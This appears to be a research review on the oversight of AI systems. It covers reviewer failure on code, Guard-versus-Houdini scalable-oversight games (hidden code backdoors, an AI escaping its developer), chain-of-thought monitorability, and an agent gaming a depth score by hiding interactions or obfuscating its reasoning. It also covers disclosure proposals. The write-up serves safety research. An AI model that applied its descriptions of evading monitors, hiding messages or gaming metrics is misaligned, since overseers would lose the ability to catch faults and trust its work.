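Reviewers who use structural complexity to decide what to check may even focus on the wrong code. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) compared more than 500,000 code samples written by people and by three AI models from 2025 or earlier. The AI-written code was generally simpler and more repetitive, yet it contained more high-risk security vulnerabilities. Reviewers who focused on the most complex code would have looked more closely at the human-written samples. Newer models may write different code, but this example shows that a low complexity score is not evidence that code is secure.

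### Bugs that the changed lines don't show

Tests with known bugs give better evidence because researchers can check each verdict. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI code reviewers and estimated the effects of several features at once. Bugs were harder to find in larger changes, which is consistent with reviewers spreading their attention more thinly. The size of the surrounding project had no significant effect once the analysis accounted for the size of the change.

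The AI reviewers' odds of finding a bug that was visible in the changed lines were 2.6 times their odds of finding one that required knowledge of the project, checks across other files or a test run. For example, if they found 40% of the less visible bugs, they would find about 63% of comparable visible ones.

This is some of the best evidence that length isn't the whole problem. But it doesn't isolate the effect of structure, because the less visible bugs are hard to see for different reasons. A reviewer may miss a bug because it depends on five files at once, or because nobody told them that the company closes its accounts on the 25th of the month. Better documentation could fix the second problem without helping with the first.

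People and AI reviewers also failed on different bugs. Compared with AI reviewers, people had 2.7 times the odds of catching problems that would make code hard to maintain, but only 0.45 times the odds of catching more severe bugs. A single difficulty score couldn't rank these bugs correctly for both, but a separate score for each kind of reviewer might work, as might one for a team that combined them.

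*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of missing knowledge. Every experiment used five Python functions with one planted bug each. Claude found all five textbook mistakes, such as a wrong leap-year rule, in every run. For bugs that depended on facts about a particular business or field, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, falling as those facts became harder to guess from the code. In another experiment, four AI reviewers from three model families examined five such bugs five times each, without a specification. Detection again ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model.

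Each bug lay within a single function, so code length and connections across a large program can't explain why reviewers missed them. Finding the bugs required knowing a rule that the code didn't state, so reading more carefully wouldn't have helped, and no measure computed from the code alone would flag these cases. Five functions are far too few to estimate how common such bugs are, but they show that several strong reviewers can miss a bug in short, simple code.

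### Guards against Houdinis

The experiments so far compare pieces of work, while *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) compares overseers and the systems they oversee. It uses four games in which one language model, the Guard, tries to stop another, the Houdini, from subverting its oversight.

| Game | What happens | Estimated oversight success at a 400-point gap |
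|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers, the Guards, try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | After three rounds of argument between two Houdinis, a judge, the Guard, picks the correct side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | The Houdini hides a fault in a program that still passes its tests, and the Guard inspects the code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | The Houdini plays an AI that tries to escape from its developer, and the Guard plays the monitor | 9.4% |

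The gap is in general skill, which the team took from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The site uses Elo ratings, the system chess players use. At a gap of 400 points, voters would prefer the stronger model about ten times out of eleven. Within each game, every model also received one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. The chance that the Guard wins is

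$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}},$$

where E<sub>G</sub> is the Guard's rating in that game and E<sub>H</sub> the Houdini's.

Engels and colleagues then fitted lines showing how these ratings change with general skill. As general skill increases, they expected ratings to stay flat while a model is too weak to play, rise steadily once it is competent, and level off once it plays perfectly. All three phases appeared in a simple counting game. For the success rates in the table, the team assumed that the steady rise continues.

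The rates in the table assume the best number of steps in a chain of overseers, where each trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, and a chain helps only in games that already favor the overseer. Suppose Guards have a 400-point advantage in a game over Houdinis of equal general skill, and each point of general skill adds one point to both ratings. In one step, overseeing a model 400 points stronger succeeds half the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 76% of the time each, or 58% together. If Guards have no such advantage, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps only 6%.

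Debate's 51.7% at a 400-point gap is little better than chance, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The other games' figures are much lower, but random play almost never wins those games.

### A curve without a cliff

Under the Elo formula, the Guard's win rate falls smoothly as the Houdini's rating rises relative to the Guard's. A Guard rated about 382 points above the Houdini wins 90% of games, one with an equal rating wins 50%, and one rated about 382 points below wins 10%. The curve has no natural breakdown point, so the rating gap at which oversight counts as failing depends on the threshold a tester chooses, such as a 90% win rate. The smoothness comes partly from the formula, which the team chose before fitting it to the games, so it isn't strong evidence that real oversight would fail gradually.

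The crossing point also depends on the game. In Debate and Wargames, Guards improved with general skill while Houdinis stayed about the same. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis improved much faster than Guards. One kind of oversight could therefore still work at a general skill gap well past the point where another fails.

Stronger Houdinis won Backdoor Code more often because they wrote more working backdoors, not because their code was harder to judge. To win, a Houdini had to write a backdoor that passed the tests, produced a wrong output on an input of the Houdini's choice, and escaped the Guard's notice. Stronger models met the first two requirements more often, but when a backdoor met both, it was no more likely to fool the Guard if a stronger model had written it.

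Even the strongest Houdinis didn't win significantly more than half their games against the weakest Guards, so the estimate of 10% oversight success seems to come from extending the fitted lines well beyond the pairs of models that played. The backdoors were also often obvious to people. None of them spanned several files or relied on subtle interactions, so the coupled logic would be a much harder test.

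As in earlier debate experiments, the judge in the Debate game didn't see the source text the debaters argued from, so its errors may reflect missing information, limited skill or persuasive debaters. The game's main result was that skill helped judges but not debaters. This is encouraging for oversight, although on one of the four sets of questions neither side's rating changed much with skill.

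### Does longer reasoning make a monitor's job easier?

OpenAI's December 2025 study *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor. An overseer who treated length as a sign of danger would therefore focus on the reasoning that was easiest to check.

A later paper, *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026), complicates this. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with different limits on answer length. To test monitorability, they added hints to questions and had a second model read the reasoning to detect whether the hints had influenced the answers. The score is the share of influenced answers that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% of the first group and clears 75% of the second scores 0.60,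 while one that flags half of all answers at random scores 0.25.

| Maximum length in training (tokens) | Average monitorability | On coding questions |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| 6,144 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| 8,192 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

Allowing longer answers in training slightly improved the model's performance but made it harder to monitor. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the extra room encouraged rambling or redundant reasoning. All three averages are fairly close to the 0.25 expected from random flagging, so the models were hard to monitor at any length.

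The two findings are compatible because OpenAI's researchers studied how much a model writes when someone uses it, whereas Xiong and colleagues changed the conditions of its training. A model that writes more can expose more steps, but training with a higher length limit can make each thousand words less informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) adds evidence that shortening can also make oversight harder, since its test models included some whose reasoning had become harder to monitor through compression. Further training substantially restored their monitorability without using feedback from a monitor.

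Difficulty had a more consistent effect than length. Monitorability fell as logic puzzles grew across three sizes, with larger puzzles needing more computation. It was also lower on a set of very hard science questions than on easier ones. Larger puzzles probably lead to longer reasoning as well. If so, longer reasoning could be more monitorable among answers to the same puzzle but less monitorable across puzzles of different sizes. Pooling all the answers might show either pattern, depending on the mix of puzzles.

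The puzzle results are perhaps the closest these studies come to testing depth, since puzzle size determines how much computation a solution needs. But they may not show that deeper reasoning is harder to follow. Xiong and colleagues think a model that can't solve a hard puzzle may use the hint without mentioning it. The monitor would then fail because the text leaves out the important step, and a more capable monitor reading the same text might do no better. A model with a long no-CoT time horizon could leave out necessary steps even on puzzles it can solve. The experiments also used small models, so the effects may differ considerably in size in the most capable ones.

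### Which experiments can separate the causes?

In ordinary work, the possible causes of reviewer failure occur together. An agent's bigger changes usually affect more files and require more background knowledge, and they may come from a stronger model. Only an experiment that varies one of these while holding the others fixed can show which caused a reviewer's mistake.

| Study | What it can separate | What remains mixed together |
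|---|---|---|
| Scalabrino and colleagues | Differences between readers and differences between pieces of code | Length and structure, since the real methods varied in both |
| Muñoz Barón and colleagues | Effects on time and effects on accuracy | Nesting and length |
| Xu and colleagues | Structure and size | Reviewers' errors, difficulty of writing the code, and popularity |
| *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* | Size of the change and visibility of the bug | Missing knowledge and connections between files |
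| *The Specification as Quality Gate* | Missing knowledge and great length | Differences among a handful of planted bugs |
| Engels and colleagues | Skill of the overseer and skill of the system it oversees | Length, knowledge and structure of each task |
| Xiong and colleagues | Training length and difficulty of the test | Steps left out and steps too hard to follow |

The evidence is strongest that reviewers fail when they lack knowledge or when the changed lines don't show the bug. Size matters too, but mostly because reviewers pay less attention to larger changes. There is weaker evidence that structure causes errors independently of size. Among these studies, only Xu and colleagues tested many structural metrics with size held fixed, and they had no record of reviewers' verdicts.

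None of these experiments compares anything like the 2,000 small, unrelated fixes with coupled logic of the same length. The results on less visible bugs suggest that reviewers would miss more faults in the coupled logic. But reviewers who didn't know the access policy could miss those faults for the same reason that Claude missed some of the planted bugs, rather than because of the number of interacting functions.

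## How could a depth measure be tested as an early warning?

Searches of research preprints from 2024 onwards found no study testing whether logical depth, sophistication or epiplexity predicts overseers' mistakes, though they could have missed older work or work that appeared elsewhere.

Some researchers have come close. *A Measure Based Generalizable Approach to Understandability* (Kushwaha, Srinivasa Ragavan and Roy, 2025) suggests using computational depth to measure how hard it is to find the useful patterns in a text or program. Computational depth is the gap between a string's complexity with and without a time limit. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) measures how far a language model can shorten a mathematical proof. It also reports that a model agreed with three of the paper's authors 85.3% of the time about which of two proofs was simpler to follow. But readers can miss an error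 in a proof that seems simple, just as developers have called code understandable after misunderstanding it.

The best template is *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026), a study of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. The researchers separate a task's work, the number of operations it needs, from its depth, the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent has to read one result before choosing the next command. To estimate depth, they told models their turn limit, which ranged from one to 80, and recorded the smallest limit at which a model succeeded. Of the automatically generated tasks that models solved, 94% needed at most three turns. Depth predicted how hard a task was even after the researchers accounted for work, but the number of turns a model took without a tight limit did not.

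That experiment measured how well models solve tasks and did not test overseers' judgment. Some of the link between depth and difficulty may also come from how depth is scored, because the score is based on models' own successes and failures. A model that solves a task only occasionally may fail at several turn limits by chance, which would make the task look deep. Anyone testing oversight should therefore compute a depth score before any overseer sees the task.

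### Varying length and coupling separately

Testers could build small versions of the coupled logic, the interacting functions that decide who may see which records. Each system would have so few users, records and kinds of request that a program could try every request and establish the correct verdict. The code changes would be 1,000, 3,000 or 10,000 lines long, and any fault would involve either a single function or two, four, eight or 16 functions acting together. If all fifteen combinations of length and number of functions occurred equally often, the length of a change would not indicate how many functions a fault involved.

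Every faulty change would have a safe twin that differed by one reversed comparison. By Bennett's slow growth law, the twins have nearly the same logical depth, so that score couldn't reveal which one was faulty. No reviewer would see both twins, and every reviewer would have the full access policy, so missing knowledge couldn't be the cause of an error. Some changes should also include intricate page-layout code that cannot affect access. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* notes that epiplexity doesn't depend on whether structure matters for a particular task, so the extra code might raise the epiplexity score without making the change any harder to judge.

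Reviewers would be randomly assigned a limit of 15 minutes, one hour or four hours, and AI monitors would get equivalent token limits. Without fixed limits, reviewers could make up for harder code by spending longer on it. They should also all see the same kind of evidence. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), AI monitors missed 38.3% of errors when they read a complete argument, and 42.2% when they had to judge it step by step before seeing its conclusion. A monitor that must interrupt an agent mid-task should be tested the second way.

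Making half of the changes faulty gives the most information per review, but *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare faults. One group of reviewers should therefore see a more realistic rate, such as one faulty change in 20. That group would need to do many more reviews, since 100 reviews would include only about five faulty changes.

Testers would start with a model that predicts reviewers' errors from length, topic, time budget and the capability gap between overseer and agent. They would then add a depth measure and check whether the predictions improved on programs that neither version of the model had seen. For example, suppose reviewers get 20% of verdicts wrong. Predicting a 20% risk for every change would give an average log loss, the measure also used for language models' predictions, of 0.72 bits per verdict. If a depth measure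 correctly split the changes into two equal groups with error risks of 5% and 35%, the loss would fall to 0.61 bits.

A fast script can't produce logically deep code, so if one generated all the changes, they would all be shallow, however tightly their functions interacted. To test logical depth, testers would have to add code that came from long searches and match it in length and coupling with code that someone wrote directly. Epiplexity describes a population, so testers would need hundreds of changes for each of the fifteen combinations and would get one score per combination.

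NLS depth limits how much serial reasoning a model can do between readable tokens. It is the same for everything one agent writes, so testing it would mean training versions of a model that run their layers once, twice or four times, and comparing versions with similar overall ability. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) describes a suitable test, in which a model tries to complete a harmful side task during its ordinary work without a monitor detecting it. If deeper versions succeeded more often, depth would have some value as an early warning.

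### Reading off a breakdown point

The numbers below are invented. Reviewers judge 100 changes, half of them faulty, at each level of coupling, and the testers have set a threshold of 90% accuracy.

| Functions that must act together | Correct verdicts out of 100, one hour each | Correct verdicts out of 100, four hours each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 98 |
| 2 | 95 | 97 |
| 4 | 91 | 95 |
| 8 | 84 | 92 |
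| 16 | 71 | 86 |

Accuracy with one hour falls below 90% somewhere between four and eight functions. To estimate where, the testers fit a logistic curve, which makes the logarithm of the odds of a correct verdict fall by a constant amount each time the number of functions, k, doubles:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} \approx 3.61 - 0.67\log_2 k.$$

Here p is the chance of a correct verdict. Setting p to 0.9 gives a breakdown point of about 4.3 functions, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.8 to 5.8. With a quarter as many reviews and the same percentages, the interval would run from about one function to nearly eight, which would be of little use to an overseer. Both intervals assume independent reviews. If the same few people did most of the reviews, the true uncertainty would be greater.

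With four hours per review, the breakdown point rises to about 10 functions, with an interval of roughly 6 to 22. The upper end is beyond the hardest changes tested, so it holds only if the curve keeps the same shape there.

The code is identical in both columns, so a breakdown point is specific to a particular overseer, budget and kind of task, not to the code or the agent that wrote it. Agents that look almost equally capable can also need different amounts of oversight. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

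*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a security monitor that failed even though researchers could recover the key reasoning steps from the model's internal activity. It attributes the failure to the monitor's limited competence, and proposes that every claim about oversight specify the monitor and the cases it covers. In one of its examples, a monitor judged all 22 test cases correctly, but that result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 13%, so it wouldn't establish 90% accuracy.

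### Why there may be no cliff

In the invented example, the one-hour breakdown point is 4.3 functions only because of the threshold chosen. A threshold of 95% would put it at two functions, and a threshold of 80% would put it at ten.

Average accuracy can decline gradually even when each reviewer's accuracy drops suddenly. Suppose every reviewer judges perfectly up to a personal limit and guesses beyond it, and equal numbers of reviewers have limits of four, eight, 16 and 32 functions. Average accuracy would be 100% at four functions, 87.5% at eight, 75% at 16, 62.5% at 32 and 50% at 64. Testers should report individual results as well as the average, because an organization that knew its reviewers' limits could send each change to someone able to judge it.

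Accuracy could also drop suddenly over time even if the curve is gradual. If one release of an agent typically combined two functions and the next combined 16, accuracy in the one-hour group would drop from 95% to 71%.

The curve doesn't determine a threshold, so someone has to choose one based on the harm that errors would cause. Accuracy alone can mislead. *Flow-by-Flow* describes a hypothetical review agency whose applications triple because of AI while better screening halves its error rate. If it used to approve 20 harmful applications out of 1,000, it would now approve 30 out of 3,000, a 50% increase in harmful approvals despite the lower error rate.

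A depth score works as an early warning only if it rises before reviewers start to fail. Testers could use current agents to fit a curve relating depth scores to reviewer error rates. They could then score the next agent's work and publish a predicted error rate before anyone reviews it. If reviews confirmed the predictions for several successive agents, an organization would have reason to act on the score. Fitting a curve to past failures is much easier, but it is much weaker evidence that the score gives early warning.

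### When the score becomes a target

According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target. Suppose a developer won't release an agent whose code changes score above 40 on average. Training for lower scores might teach the agent to write code with fewer interactions, as the developer intended. But the agent might instead learn to move those interactions into a configuration file that the scoring tool doesn't read.

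Training can affect even text that nobody scores. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that rewarding a model for safe-looking outputs can make its written reasoning look safe too, without removing the bad behavior. This happens partly because the habit generalizes from outputs to reasoning, and partly because safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces both. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises a similar concern about human feedback, which rewards research for appearing correct to reviewers. The errors that remain are then the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

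Optimizing a score doesn't always backfire. *Monitorability Is Trainable* improved monitorability by rewarding models for reasoning text that carries information about their own outputs. The training worked even on a model that had learned to evade a monitor, and in models whose reasoning had not been degraded, it helped monitors predict unsafe responses. This reward may be safer than a penalty for high depth because it trains a model to reveal information, whereas the penalty would train it to stop showing a warning sign. But monitoring also requires that the monitor can use the information, so stronger training might still favor text that a monitor can't use.

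Developers can check whether an agent is gaming the depth measure by keeping some reviewers' verdicts out of training and release decisions. Suppose these reviewers missed 5% of the faults in changes that scored 30 before training, and 15% in changes with the same score afterwards. The agent would have learned to lower its score without making its work correspondingly easier to judge.

A model can't lower its own NLS depth during ordinary training, because the architecture and training recipe fix it in advance. A developer's training choices can still make the measure misleading, however. Sheffield and colleagues warn that a shallow model trained on a deep model's outputs could pick up skills it would not have learned under human monitoring, such as hiding messages in its written reasoning. Its measured depth would still be low, so they suggest that companies disclose when they train on outputs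 from deep models. Architectural measures are harder for an agent to game than measures of its output because, unlike those, they don't reflect most of what it learns.

### Redwood's disclosure proposal

Redwood Research published its proposal on 10 September 2026, a week after the reports about GPT-6 Astra's architecture. It asks AI companies for three kinds of disclosure:

- **Depth reports.** Companies would regularly publish the rough distribution of opaque serial depth across their near-frontier models, and outsiders would verify it. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including internal prototypes.
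- **Evidence about monitorability.** Companies would share their test results, perhaps every six months. Outside experts would see the unredacted results and run experiments of their own.
- **A policy.** Each company would say which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would show that a risky design is still monitorable, and how it trades monitorability against performance.

Evaluators may not need to see a secret architecture. Redwood suggests that interviewing employees could be enough if employees also have a way to report false statements to the evaluator.

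Depth reports would be most useful for catching a switch to latent reasoning, since a report that covered prototypes could show the jump in depth before release. Redwood argues that it is also cheaper to stop work at the prototype stage on a design that can't be monitored well enough.

Depth reports could miss unreadable communication between agents because it may add little depth, so Redwood also wants companies to say whether their agents share parts of their stored internal state. The reports also would not show whether better training had let a model do more with the same layers. To detect that, Redwood suggests comparing gains in ability without written reasoning with gains in overall ability. If earlier models gained one point without written reasoning for every two points overall, a new method that added three points without written reasoning for every two overall would stand out.

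Companies would also have to count depth over the whole run. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* (MBaert, 2026) gives the example of a model that loops up to ten times per token but stores the results of only five loops. The sixth loop overwrites the first loop's stored result, so the next token's first loop can read the sixth loop's result. The unreadable path then gets longer with every token, even though each token uses at most ten loops. OpenAI publicly stated that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, without specifying whether this covers one token or a whole run.

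MBaert also tested models on long chains of arithmetic without written reasoning. Astra's 50% success horizon was about four times that of the next best OpenAI model and seven times GPT-4's. Astra sometimes used statistical shortcuts, but it still led roughly threefold on versions of the task designed to block them. If OpenAI's figure covers whole runs, a depth report would have given little warning of this gain.

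No developer appears to have replied publicly to Redwood's proposal. Four days before it came out, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring written reasoning was "progressively diminishing". He gave three causes: models' reasoning increasingly mixes with communication that OpenAI has to supervise, models are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. He said OpenAI would withhold further scaling as needed, but didn't say what level of monitorability would trigger this. He also called for mandatory safety standards, which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

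OpenAI has since published some of the evidence Redwood asked for. Its November study examined how architecture affects a model's ability to reason without a chain of thought, and draganover urges other laboratories to follow OpenAI in publishing how that ability relates to perplexity. But *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* finds that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind discloses all four of the indicators it recommends for the quality of written reasoning and the effectiveness of monitoring.

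Some researchers want commitments to cover both test results and architecture. A reply in *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, a forum discussion about unreadable reasoning, argues that monitorability tests alone will overestimate safety. The dispute over OpenAI's Astra model shows why both would help. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that OpenAI attributes the model's lower monitorability to greater capability rather than its architecture, but the post's author thinks the decline is too large for capability alone to explain. Verified depths and test results for OpenAI's internal prototypes could help settle this. OpenAI's explanation would be much stronger if monitorability had fallen just as far in equally capable prototypes without the new architecture.
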